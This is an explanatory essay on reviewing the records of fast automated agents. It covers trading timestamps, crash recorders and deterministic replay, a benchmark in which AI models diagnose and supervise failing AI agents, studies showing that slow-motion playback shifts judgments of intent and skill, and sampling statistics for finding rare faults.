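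In 2016, the SEC set the 100-microsecond limit for exchanges to help regulators put orders on different exchanges in sequence, according to a statement quoted in RNT Foundation's *100 microseconds New Standard for US Markets* (2016). That limit is too loose for the London races, which are usually won by 5 to 10 microseconds. Reviewers can put those races in order because the messages all reached the same exchange.

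A time stamp can also look more accurate than it is. The EU's time stamps use steps of 0.1 microseconds, a thousand times finer than the clock error it allows. The extra digits help a reviewer order events from the same clock, but not events from two clocks that may be 200 microseconds apart.

Even with perfect clocks, two firms' records may not match, because one might timestamp an order when its program decides to send it and the other when the order leaves the building. The European Commission therefore requires exchanges and traders to know exactly where in their systems they apply timestamps, and to show that the place stays the same. They must review this at least once a year. In the US, an exchange's 2026 filing on govinfo proposes selling a service that aligns customers' clocks with its own, so that both sides can compare their timings of the same message.

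Investigators need to know when clocks break the limits. An exchange must report any clock that stays more than 100 microseconds off for at least a second. The CAT NMS Plan requires a broker to report a clock that is off by 100 milliseconds, or one that passes the 50-millisecond limit ten times within 24 hours. A broker therefore doesn't have to report a clock that is 60 milliseconds off nine times in a day.

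In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, check them before trading opens and again during the day, and save the results for at least three years. Current rules from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, require firms to save the results for five years. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that the audit trail already keeps data for less time than it once did. People who discover a problem after three years may no longer have the records to investigate it.

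### Recorders in cars and games

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves readings from just before and during a crash. For many years US rules required five seconds of speed and braking data before the crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024 the US road safety agency adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

The car in the first section hit a barrier half a second after it swerved. At two readings a second, the record might contain only one reading from the swerve, and at ten it would contain about five. Neither record would show why the car swerved, because the required data don't include what the car's cameras saw. A near miss may leave no record at all, since the recorder saves data only when something like a collision triggers it. UN rules require some automated cars to have a separate recorder that logs when the automation was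 on and when it prompted the driver to take over. That log helps establish whether the driver or the automation was in control, but not whether the steering was sensible.

Many computer games keep a much more complete record in a much smaller file. A StarCraft replay file stores the starting situation and each player's commands but no pictures, and the game recalculates the rest. This works because the game is deterministic, meaning the same start and the same commands always produce the same result. Similarly, anyone with the list of moves from a chess game can set up every position. But if an update makes one type of soldier stronger, the old commands will produce a different battle, so watching the old replay requires the old version of the game.

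Ordinary software is harder to repeat because it depends on the time of day, data from the network and the order in which the processor runs different tasks. The debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, records these influences while a program runs. It then supplies them again at the same points, so the program repeats the same steps. Engineers call this deterministic replay, and it lets them examine a fault that lasted a millisecond as many times as they like.

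### Changing one action

StarCraft II also lets players stop a replay and continue the game from that point themselves. Reviewers can similarly restore a recorded situation, change one of the agent's actions, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome improves. Before changing anything, they should replay the original actions and check that they get the original results. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a faulty restoration for the effect of the changed action.

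They also need a comparison, because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second try without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this comparison into a test of how well AI models diagnose other agents' failures. A model reads the record of a failed task, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. Software then repeats all the earlier actions to restore the situation just before that step, and checks that every result matches the record byte for byte. It takes the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone until it finishes or runs out of steps.

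The software does this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The score, which the researchers call causal repair, is

(1/*k*) Σ *Yⱼ*(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Yⱼ*(*t*, *aₜ*),

where *t* is the chosen step, *a*′ is the replacement, *aₜ* is the original action, and *k* is 5. *Yⱼ* is 1 if the agent completes the task on try *j* and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once with its original action, the score is 80% − 20%, or +60 points. The second term is a placebo, because it restarts the agent in the same way without changing what it does.

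As a placebo, the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, and the agents succeeded 28% of the time. Without that comparison, someone who picked steps at random would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The rate depends on which failures are re-run, and Canale and Soulis cite a study by Luan and colleagues in which unguided reruns fixed only 7%. They also describe several earlier studies that re-ran agents with a changed step, none of which reported a placebo at the same step.

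### Thirteen models and 62 failures

The failures came from a simulated office of an online retailer, where small AI models worked out compensation for late deliveries and handled product recalls. The tasks contained traps such as an outdated policy, two customers with similar names, or a handwritten correction on a photographed form. A program checked the final result exactly, and refunds had to be correct to the cent.

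Canale and Soulis wanted failures that agents would not easily fix on a second try. They started with 792 attempts and kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then restarted each remaining run five times at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and discarded the failure if the agent recovered more than once. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

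Thirteen leading models diagnosed the failures. Each model saw the whole record and knew that the agent had failed, but not why. Scores ranged from +32.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for xAI's Grok 4.7. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4. There were five failures that no model repaired.

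In one case, an agent sent a customer an incomplete e-mail about compensation for late deliveries. Seven models replaced the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five tries, compared with one in five for the placebo. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, although it succeeded in three of five tries with its original refund. Without the re-runs, a reviewer might have found Gemini's diagnosis convincing.

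The score doesn't necessarily show where a failure began. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a reviewer can repair the run by making the agent read the document or by correcting the refund. Canale and Soulis count either repair as correct. That is reasonable if the reviewer wants to know what would have worked, but a reviewer who wants to stop the agent from skipping documents needs to know about step 5.

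Agreement among reviewers would have been a poor substitute for re-running. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but came eighth on causal repair. Always choosing the last step didn't work well either. When Canale and Soulis forced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to replace the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Yet in earlier test collections they cite, naming the last step matched the human or AI label for 67% to 96% of failures.

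### Explaining a failure and preventing it

The researchers also tested whether five models, acting as supervisors, could prevent the same failures during a run. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor saw everything the agent had done so far and could let the pending action proceed or replace it. The supervisor could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed to count false alarms, and subtracted five points for each intervention.

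After that charge, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged +29.1 points over the 87 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model whose weights anyone can download, averaged +27.5. The difference between the two was too small to rank them. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, with +18.1.

Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the failures afterwards. On the 62 failing runs, without the charge for intervening, they compared as follows:

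| Model | Diagnosing afterwards | Intervening live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol's difference was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −23 to −5. Sol's interventions helped less, although it was an excellent supervisor by hits and false alarms alone. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones.

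Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order. Interventions of this kind made up 81% of Sol's total in failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. In 40% of the runs where Sol both intervened and diagnosed the failure afterwards, it intervened before the step it chose in its diagnosis.

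The live supervisor could act only before irreversible actions, while the reviewer could choose any step, which may explain part of the gap. But 90% of Sol's valid diagnoses were of steps where it could have intervened live, and those diagnoses scored +48.2. Canale and Soulis have not run the most direct test, which would limit both roles to the same steps.

The experiment shows that explaining a failure and preventing it can be separate abilities, but it doesn't measure how well people do either, because all of these reviewers and supervisors were AI models. Speed didn't cause Sol's difficulty, since the run waited at every decision. A person supervising a fast agent would face the same uncertainty about how the run will end, usually with much less time. The results also come from one simulated office, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

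### Where re-running breaks

Chance makes the result of any single re-run unreliable. If an agent succeeds half the time, a success rate measured from five tries has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/5), or about 22 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 32 points, so an apparent improvement of 30 points on one failure could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 5 points would take 200 tries with each action.

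Averaging over 62 failures makes the overall scores much steadier, but a person reviewing one accident has only one case. The diagnosis can also vary from one attempt to the next. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures a second time, its average score fell only from +37.1 to +33.5, but its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. Saving the random numbers that an agent used lets a reviewer repeat the original run exactly, but it doesn't show how often the changed version would succeed.

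Re-running also becomes harder when other agents would have reacted to the change. European trading firms must be able to replay their orders and trades, which lets them see what happened. But suppose a reviewer wants to know what would have happened if a program had sold half as many shares. The record contains the orders that other firms sent in response to the full sale, and some of those firms would have acted differently after a smaller one. Leaving their orders unchanged gives a wrong answer, and replacing them requires a model of each firm's strategy. Even a short re-run has this problem, because rival programs can react within microseconds. The customers in the simulated retailer never reacted to anything, which made the agents' mistakes much easier to study.

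A re-run can go wrong if the record leaves out part of the situation, such as a message waiting in a queue or a website that has since changed. The byte-for-byte check detects this only if the missing part affects something before the changed step. Suppose the record omits a customer's credit limit, which the agent never looked up in the original run. Every original action would replay perfectly, but if the replacement action made the agent look up the limit, the result would depend on a value that nobody had saved. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem because their whole office was a single data structure that they could restore completely. They could not guarantee that the agents would stay the same, since companies sometimes update the models they offer online. Researchers can prevent such changes by keeping their own copy of a downloadable model.

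Reviewers can't restore the physical world to an earlier state, so they have to re-run a physical machine's behavior in a simulator. Suppose an automated car traveling at 30 meters a second hit a stopped truck, and an engineer wants to know whether braking 75 meters before the truck would have prevented the crash. If the simulator assumes the car can slow by 7 meters a second every second, the simulated car stops after 64 meters, with 11 to spare. But if the road was wet and the real car could slow by only 5 meters a second every second, it would have needed 90 meters to stop and would still have hit the truck at about 12 meters a second (44 km/h).

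The engineer can repeat the simulation for a range of road conditions and see whether the answer changes. Checking that the simulator reproduces the original crash also helps, but it would not reveal the error if the car never braked in the original, because the grip of the tires hardly mattered then. Simulating a different steering action adds another problem, because the car would have moved to places where its cameras never recorded anything. The simulator has to generate those images, and the driving software may respond to them differently than it would to a real road.

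## How playback speed changes judgments

A reviewer who only wants to see what happened can slow down the recording instead of using a simulator. People can then work out the order of events that went by too quickly at full speed. But slowing a recording can also change how they judge the events, and nearly all the evidence about this comes from videos of people.

### How much to slow a recording

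Playback speed is the speed of a recording relative to the original event, so at 0.25x everything takes four times as long. People can usually order simple events when each state lasts about 200 milliseconds. A reviewer can therefore find the slowdown by dividing 200 by *d*, the shortest state duration in the record, in milliseconds:

slowdown = 200/*d*.

A game-playing agent that acts every 100 milliseconds needs to be played back at half speed, while market events 1 millisecond apart need to be slowed by a factor of 200. At that speed, one second of trading takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds to watch, and a 6.5-hour trading day takes 1,300 hours, or about 163 eight-hour working days.

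| Record | Shortest state | Slowdown | Time to watch one second | Time to watch it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour game, ten actions a second | 100 ms | 2 | 2 seconds | 2 hours |
| 25-millisecond crash in ten equal steps | 2.5 ms | 80 | 80 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6.5-hour US trading day, events 1 ms apart | 1 ms | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 54 days |
| 8.5-hour London trading day, races won by 5 microseconds | 0.005 ms | 40,000 | 11 hours | 39 years |

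A single crash is easy to watch even at 80 times slower, but nobody can watch a whole day of trading this way, so reviewers have to choose which moments to look at. Software could instead slow only the busy stretches. But a 5-millisecond burst slowed 200 times takes as long to watch as a one-second lull at normal speed, so the screen should always show the current playback speed.

The 200-millisecond figure suits simple displays. If every action adds an eight-word line to a log, a person who reads four words a second needs two seconds for each action, so the game agent's slowdown rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20.

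Slowing a recording adds no detail. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second takes one every 20 milliseconds. When the recording is played 200 times slower, each picture stays on the screen for four seconds, but the reviewer still can't see what happened between one picture and the next.

### Slow motion and perceived intent

Courts and sports officials often use slow-motion video to decide whether somebody meant to cause harm. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, tested whether the slow motion itself affects that decision. In four experiments with 1,610 people, some viewers saw a violent act at normal speed and others in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion tended to think the act was more intentional.

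One video was surveillance footage of a robber shooting a store clerk. The slow version ran 2.25 times slower than the original, according to Business Insider's *Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video*. Another video showed an illegal helmet-to-helmet tackle in American football. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* reports that viewers of the slow version thought the tackler had tried harder to hit the other player's helmet, had more of a plan to do so, and had more opportunity to avoid it.

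Converse and his co-authors attribute the effect partly to viewers' feeling that the person had more time to act. A robber who fires within a second of being startled may have acted on reflex. If the same second takes more than two seconds on screen, viewers may feel that he had time to reconsider.

The researchers also used viewers' answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have begun deliberating with all 12 members ready to convict after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after watching in slow motion.

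That fourfold difference arises largely because all 12 jurors must agree. If jurors decided independently, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 would mean that each juror had about a 76% chance of being ready to convict, and 150 would mean about an 85% chance. Slow motion would thus change the opinion of about 9 people in 100, which is a better guide to how much it might affect a single overseer.

Knowing how much time had really passed reduced the effect, but viewers still felt that the shooter had more time when they saw him in slow motion, and still judged him more harshly. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, seeing the video at both speeds also reduced the effect without eliminating it. Caruso told Chicago Booth that this "helps a little".

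These experiments show that speed changes judgments of intent, but they can't show which speed gives the better judgment, because nobody knows exactly what the robber or the tackler intended. People might see too much intent in slow motion, too little at normal speed, or both.

### Two tests of elite referees

Most of these viewers had no training in judging the kind of act they saw. Soccer referees are trained to judge tackles, and they have to do it in a few seconds. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) tested 88 elite referees from five European countries on 60 tackles from international matches.

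Each referee saw half the tackles at normal speed and half at 0.25x, and watched each clip once. Both versions showed the same action, so the average clip lasted about 3 seconds at normal speed and 12 in slow motion. The referees then chose no card, a yellow card (a warning) or a red card (which sends the player off). Two former international referees had already settled on a correct decision for every tackle, with help from a senior refereeing official when they disagreed.

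The referees agreed with this panel 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at normal speed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they gave harsher penalties in slow motion. The researchers estimated the effect with a model of the form

ln[*P*(*Y* ≤ *j*)/*P*(*Y* > *j*)] = *θⱼ* − *β*₁ − *β*₂,

where *Y* is the referee's decision and *j* is a penalty level. The threshold *θⱼ* sets how often referees go above that level, *β*₁ depends on the panel's decision, and *β*₂ is 0 at normal speed and 0.90 in slow motion. The full model also allows for stricter referees and worse-looking tackles. Since *e*^0.90 is about 2.5, slow motion made the odds of a harsher decision about 2.5 times as high.

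Putting the published estimates into this formula gives the chance of each decision for a typical referee and a typical tackle:

| Panel's decision | Referee gives no card: normal, slow | Referee gives yellow: normal, slow | Referee gives red: normal, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 49%, 28% | 50%, 69% | 1%, 2% |
| Yellow | 13%, 6% | 81%, 81% | 6%, 13% |
| Red | 1%, 0.5% | 58%, 37% | 41%, 63% |

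Accuracy changed so little because slow motion improved referees' decisions on some tackles and worsened them on others. In slow motion, referees matched the panel more often when the panel had chosen a red card and less often when it had chosen no card. Slow motion may have made them more willing to give severe penalties.

The effect of that shift on accuracy depends on how common red-card tackles are. The panel had given a red card to 18 of the 60 tackles, a far higher share than in ordinary play. Suppose a league reviewed 1,000 tackles, of which 900 deserved no card, 90 a yellow and 10 a red. If the percentages in the table held, slow motion would raise the number of correct red cards from about 4 to 6 and the number of wrong ones from about 14 to 32. The estimate for tackles that deserve no card is rough, since the experiment included only six of them.

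Slow motion may have made the panel harsher too, because its members could watch at either speed. If so, agreeing with the panel more often on red cards wouldn't mean the referees had judged those tackles better. Spitz and colleagues doubt this explanation, partly because Converse and his co-authors found less bias when people saw both speeds, but they couldn't check which version the panel had relied on.

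In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, Mather and Breivik (2020) tested 80 elite officials in England and got a different result. The officials judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The referees on the field had given only a foul for 20 of these, a yellow card for 20 and a red card for 20. The officials watched two clips of each incident, then rated the contact, said whether the act was deliberate, and chose a penalty.

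Officials called the act deliberate 53.8% of the time when both clips were in slow motion and 56.3% when both were at normal speed. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it went in the opposite direction from the one Converse and his co-authors had found. In slow motion, officials judged yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, but penalties were no harsher overall.

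Mather and Breivik suggest that slow motion could help officials tell moderate offenses from severe ones. Their evidence is limited, because they compared the officials' judgments with the decisions made on the field, which could have been wrong. Although the officials distinguished more sharply between yellow and red cards in slow motion, they agreed with a panel of senior referees who later reviewed the incidents about as often as they did at normal speed (55.4% versus 55.0%).

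### Why the referee studies may disagree

All of Mather and Breivik's clips lasted six seconds. At normal speed, officials saw six seconds of play, including the build-up and the aftermath. At 0.25x, they saw only 1.5 seconds, centered on the contact. Some of the difference in their judgments may therefore have come from seeing less of the play. For example, a long run toward an opponent can make a tackle look reckless, and the slow clip might leave out that run.

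Spitz and colleagues avoided that problem, but their referees had four times as long to examine the slow clips. Researchers who change the speed of a single viewing can keep either the action or the viewing time the same, but not both. They could solve this by comparing one slow viewing with four viewings of the same clip at normal speed. Both groups would then see the same action for the same total time.

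The questions also differed. Spitz and colleagues asked only about fouls and cards, so their result doesn't directly show that referees saw more intent. Mather and Breivik did ask about intent, but officials could answer only "deliberate" or "not deliberate", which might hide small changes. In the football-tackle experiment by Converse and colleagues, viewers used a scale from 0 to 100 but saw only one tackle.

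None of these differences fully explains why only one of the two groups of elite referees gave harsher penalties overall. But neither study found that slow motion made card decisions more accurate. A reviewer who slows a recording to judge how bad an action was may feel more certain without judging any better.

Slow motion is more useful for establishing facts. Spitz and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment with staged fouls, referees were better at deciding whether a foul had occurred when they watched in slow motion. The benefit was clearest at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing each other at once. They also cite a study in which assistant referees judged offside more accurately at slower playback speeds. Offside depends on where players are when a teammate passes the ball.

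Soccer's rules for video review follow the same division. According to the 2019/20 rules that Mather and Breivik quote, officials should generally use slow motion for facts, such as where an offense took place or which part of the body touched the ball. They should use normal speed to judge the intensity of an offense or decide whether a handball was an offense. Spitz and colleagues favor this restriction on slow motion, while Mather and Breivik think soccer could relax it.

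An overseer could separate the two kinds of question in the same way. In the earlier drone example, slow motion can help the overseer determine whether the agent broke the safety rule, which is a question of fact, but it may also affect the overseer's judgment of whether the agent flew recklessly.

### Showing the true speed or time

Labeling a video with its playback speed may not correct the effect of slow motion on judgments of intent. In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) showed four basketball fouls to 102 people at normal speed, 0.5x and 0.25x. About half the viewers saw a label with the speed. People rated the fouls as more intentional at 0.25x than at normal speed, and the increase was about the same with or without the label.

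At 0.5x, the rise in perceived intent was too small to distinguish from chance. That is mildly reassuring for the game agent, which only needs to be slowed to half speed, though a larger study might find a small effect. Viewers were also more likely to spot the fouls in slow motion, and 0.5x worked about as well as 0.25x. Reviewers may therefore gain little by slowing a recording more than they need to.

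People who saw the label gave lower ratings of intent at every speed, including normal speed. This difference appeared only after the researchers expanded their sample from the planned 40 people to 102, so it needs another test. Even if the difference is real, lowering all the ratings wouldn't remove the bias. A company that labeled only slow clips could make its verdicts less comparable.

Viewers also misjudge how long the original event took. In *Time and video speed perception*, Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025) showed 177 people everyday actions, such as pouring tea, at normal speed, 2.3 times slower and 2.3 times faster. People's typed estimates of the real duration in seconds were, on average, 34% too long for slow clips and 17% too short for normal ones. The same kind of event therefore seemed about 60% longer in slow motion than at normal speed.

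Estimates of duration were 22% too short for sped-up clips, so a reviewer who fast-forwards through hours of an agent's work may underestimate how long it spent stuck on a problem. *From slow motion to time lapse*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that people misjudge a video's speed more the further it is from the original speed.

Steinhof and colleagues found that people who watched slow-motion clips overestimated how long the original events lasted, and that underestimating the slowdown doesn't explain the error. People also underestimated how long the slow clip itself lasted, and the two mistakes largely canceled out. If they had calculated the original duration from their own estimates of the clip's length and speed, they would have come close to the right answer on average.

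This may help explain why labels and reminders don't fully work. A viewer can know that an event took half a second and still have watched it for two seconds. Hüttner and colleagues likewise found that ratings of intent were related to how much time viewers felt the player had, but not to their estimates of the duration in seconds. They asked for the ratings of intent and felt time together, which may have encouraged similar answers.

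Slow motion can also affect how people see the next clip. Mather and Breivik cite experiments in which normal-speed action seemed up to 30% faster after people had watched slow-motion video for a while. The officials in their own study rated contact as heavier when they saw an incident in slow motion before normal speed than when they saw it in the opposite order. Their ratings of intent and choice of penalty didn't depend reliably on the order. A reviewer who needs both speeds could watch at normal speed first and write down a verdict before slowing the recording.

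An on-screen clock is still useful because it lets the overseer measure durations instead of guessing them. If a warning appeared 80 milliseconds before a collision, the overseer can read that number and compare it with how long the system needed to brake. But the clock can't be expected to cancel every impression the replay creates.

### Do faster movements look more skilled?

People also use speed to judge ability. In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception*, Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2019) used ten videos of people moving small objects with surgical instruments in a training exercise. Five of the performers were clearly experts and five clearly novices. The researchers had 40 online workers, who weren't surgeons, rate each video at nine speeds from 0.4x to 3.6x.

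The workers rated efficiency, depth perception, use of both hands and handling of tissue, for a total score of 4 to 20 points. Each 0.4x increase in speed added an average of 0.72 points to experts' scores and 0.24 to novices'. At those rates, playing a video at 2x instead of normal speed would add about 1.8 points for an expert and 0.6 for a novice. The experts' scores leveled off above about 2.4x.

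Speeding up the video raised ratings of depth perception and tissue handling almost as much as ratings of efficiency, so raters were not only rewarding people who seemed to finish sooner. Kelly and colleagues suggest that fast playback made the experts' movements look smoother and hid their few small mistakes, while the novices' mistakes remained obvious.

Faster playback widened the gap between experts and novices in that study, but a later study of real operations found the opposite. In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill* (Kelly, Heller and colleagues, 2020), online workers rated one-minute clips from 56 operations that surgeons had performed with remotely controlled robots. Half the surgeons had scored in the top fifth of a larger group and half in the bottom fifth, although all were competent.

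Each 0.8x increase in speed added 0.16 points to the top group's skill ratings and 0.27 to the bottom group's, on a scale from 5 to 25. At 3.6x, the two groups looked about equally skilled. Speeding up the video helped separate clear beginners from experts but made it harder to separate good surgeons from very good ones, which is closer to what overseers do when they compare two capable agents.

These effects were also much smaller than those in the training exercise. Going from normal speed to 2x would add about 0.2 points for the top surgeons and 0.3 for the others. But most of the original scores were between 20 and 22, so a few tenths of a point could change which of two surgeons ranked higher.

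The robots in these operations made no decisions of their own, so both studies measured judgments of human skill. If the same bias applies to autonomous machines, a robot arm could look clumsier in slow motion and more skilled in a sped-up demonstration. A fair comparison of two agents should show both at the same playback speed or use measurements that don't depend on how the movement looks.

In the training study, Kelly and colleagues calculated several such measurements from the instruments' movements, including smoothness and the number of separate hand movements. Most of these measurements changed very little when the researchers adjusted the data to match the faster videos, and they didn't separate experts from novices any better at high speed. An overseer could use similar measurements to check whether a robot that looks hesitant in slow motion actually stops and starts more than another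 robot.

### Speed and the appearance of a mind

In 2007 the psychologists Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner reported that people see more of a mind in things that move at about human speed. When the people, animals, robots and animations in their studies moved much faster or slower than people usually do, viewers gave them less credit for qualities such as thought and intention. The researchers called this timescale bias.

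This and the finding that slow motion makes an act look more intentional can both be true, because they concern different judgments. Someone can think that a slow-moving figure isn't very intelligent and also that it had plenty of time to avoid hitting somebody. Hüttner and colleagues warn that sufficiently slow movement may stop looking human, so results from 0.25x may not apply to much slower replays.

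Later work raised doubts about how general timescale bias is. In the undergraduate thesis *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) showed people videos of a person walking slowly, at medium speed or fast. The bias did not appear when all the speeds were within the normal human range. One thesis can't settle the matter, but the bias may require speeds that look strange.

*Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) proposed a different explanation for the original results. In two studies with videos of people walking, viewers attributed more good mental traits and fewer bad ones to people who walked at an average speed. If average speed simply made people seem to have more of a mind, viewers should have attributed more of both. The researchers concluded that viewers had a better overall impression of people who moved at an average speed. They tested this only with human walkers,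 so it may not explain the results for robots.

The timing of a robot's movement can also affect what people infer about the robot. In 2017, the roboticists Allan Zhou, Anca Dragan and their colleagues had a robot arm follow the same path with different timing. The timing affected viewers' judgments of how confident the robot was, how natural its movement was, and how heavy an object it was carrying. The researchers wanted robots to use timing deliberately, so that people could better understand the robots' actions.

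In that experiment, timing could be a real clue, since a designer might program a robot to slow down when it is unsure. A replay can add the same clue by accident. A confident robot replayed at 0.25x may look hesitant or heavily loaded, even though it didn't at its original speed. The experiment didn't test replays, but it showed that people read meaning into a machine's timing even when its path stays the same.

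In *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*, Schütz, Betsch and Plessner (2026) ran three experiments using animated clips, 0.5 to 2 seconds long, of stick figures committing fouls or attacking each other. A fourth experiment used real sports video. Viewers tended to see more intent in slower clips. The reactions of animated bystanders also affected the results, but crowd noise, whether friendly or hostile, made no difference.

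The effect therefore doesn't require realistic footage, and an overseer's screen may show no more detail than a stick-figure cartoon. But the figures still represented people. None of the slow-motion studies of intent described here asked viewers to judge a trading program, a car's controller or a software agent, so applying their results to fast agents is an extrapolation.

### When normal speed shows nothing

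Soccer officials can return to normal speed to judge force or intent, but someone reviewing events a millisecond apart can't, because those events are too fast to see at normal speed. The replay has to be slowed by a factor of 200, far more than in the intent studies, which mostly slowed footage by a factor of two to four. The bias might grow at such speeds, or it might disappear because the movement no longer seems to come from something with a mind.

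Very slow playback may also hide causes. Spitz and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Albert Michotte in which one shape moved up to another and the second then moved away. Viewers spontaneously said that the first had launched the second. When the shapes moved much more slowly, viewers saw two independent movements. A reviewer watching one robot bump another at 1/200 speed might see the contact but not get the impression of a push. Force measurements would be a better way than another replay to determine whether one robot pushed the other.

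The feeling that an agent had time to reconsider is especially unreliable for software. Suppose a trading program responds to a price change in 1 millisecond. Played back 200 times slower, the response seems to take 200 milliseconds, about as long as an alert person takes to press a button. Played back 2,000 times slower, the program seems to wait two seconds. A processor that runs 3 billion cycles a second completes 3 million in the real millisecond, but the program may use them to perform the same fixed calculation every time, with no step that could change the response.

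Reviewers can instead answer the question from the program's design and records. They can ask what information had arrived before the program acted, whether it checked that information, and whether it could still have canceled the order. A program that received a correction 0.4 milliseconds before sending the order might have had time to use it, but if the correction arrived 0.1 milliseconds after sending, the program could only have tried to cancel. When playback is slowed 200 times, these gaps last 80 and 20 milliseconds, and a viewer could easily confuse them.

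The intent studies apply more directly when a recording shows the human overseer. Suppose a camera films a test driver in an automated car during the half second before a crash. At one-eighth speed, that half second lasts four seconds, longer than the 2.7 seconds that drivers take on average to regain control. An investigator watching the replay might feel that the driver had plenty of time to act, and blame the driver instead of the car, even though no ordinary driver could have prevented the crash.

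A company can test whether playback speed affects its own reviewers. It could choose recordings that show known faults in its agents' behavior, randomly assign each reviewer a slower or faster version, and ask separately what happened and whether the behavior was acceptable. If slower playback makes reviewers' accounts of what happened more accurate, they should use it to establish what happened. If it also changes their verdicts on identical behavior, they should base those verdicts on measurements.

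For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one implied by the simulated juries, from 76% to 85%, the company would need about 300 independent verdicts at each speed. Ten reviewers who each judged the same 30 clips would give 300 verdicts, but these wouldn't be fully independent, so the company would need more reviewers or more clips.

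## Choosing which moments people review

At any playback speed, people can watch only a small part of what a fast agent does. Someone has to choose which moments they see, and a bad choice can make a faulty agent look safe or a good one look clumsy.

Reviewers can watch randomly chosen clips, look at the moments when an alarm went off, or use the agent's own estimates of which moments mattered. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers have time to check 1,000. A random sample of that size will contain 0.1 faults on average, so reviewers will probably find nothing. If an alarm flags 1,000 actions, including 60 of the faulty ones, reviewers have a chance to find all 60. But they learn nothing about the 40 faults that the alarm missed. They may also overestimate how often the agent makes faulty actions, because 6% of the actions they see are faulty, compared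 with 0.01% overall.

### What a clean random sample proves

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults but a good way to estimate how common they are. If a share *p* of clips contain a fault, the chance that *n* independent clips are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers check a random sample of clips, each showing one action, and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about three divided by the number of clips. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean clips the bound is 1%, so the agent could still make one mistake in every 100 actions. If it acts ten times a second, that is a mistake every ten seconds on average.

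| Clean clips | Fault rate they still allow | Viewing time at 30 seconds a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 25,000 hours |

The reviewing in the last row would take one person more than 12 working years. Even these figures assume that reviewers catch every fault they are shown. If they catch only a share *h*, the bound rises to 3/(*hn*). For example, if a reviewer who catches 60% of faults finds none in 300 clips, the bound is one fault in 60 clips.

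The clips must also be independent. A hundred clips from each of three sunny drives are closer to three observations than to 300, and none of them shows how the car behaves in rain. Updating the agent causes a similar problem, because the old clips show a version that no longer runs.

A random sample can also test an alarm. Suppose reviewers check the 1,000 flagged actions and find the 60 faults, then check 3,000 random unflagged actions and find none. Up to 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged actions, or almost 1,000 actions, could still be faulty. The reviewers would need a much larger sample to tell whether the alarm caught 60 faults out of 100 or 60 out of more than 1,000.

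### How HIGHLIGHTS picks moments

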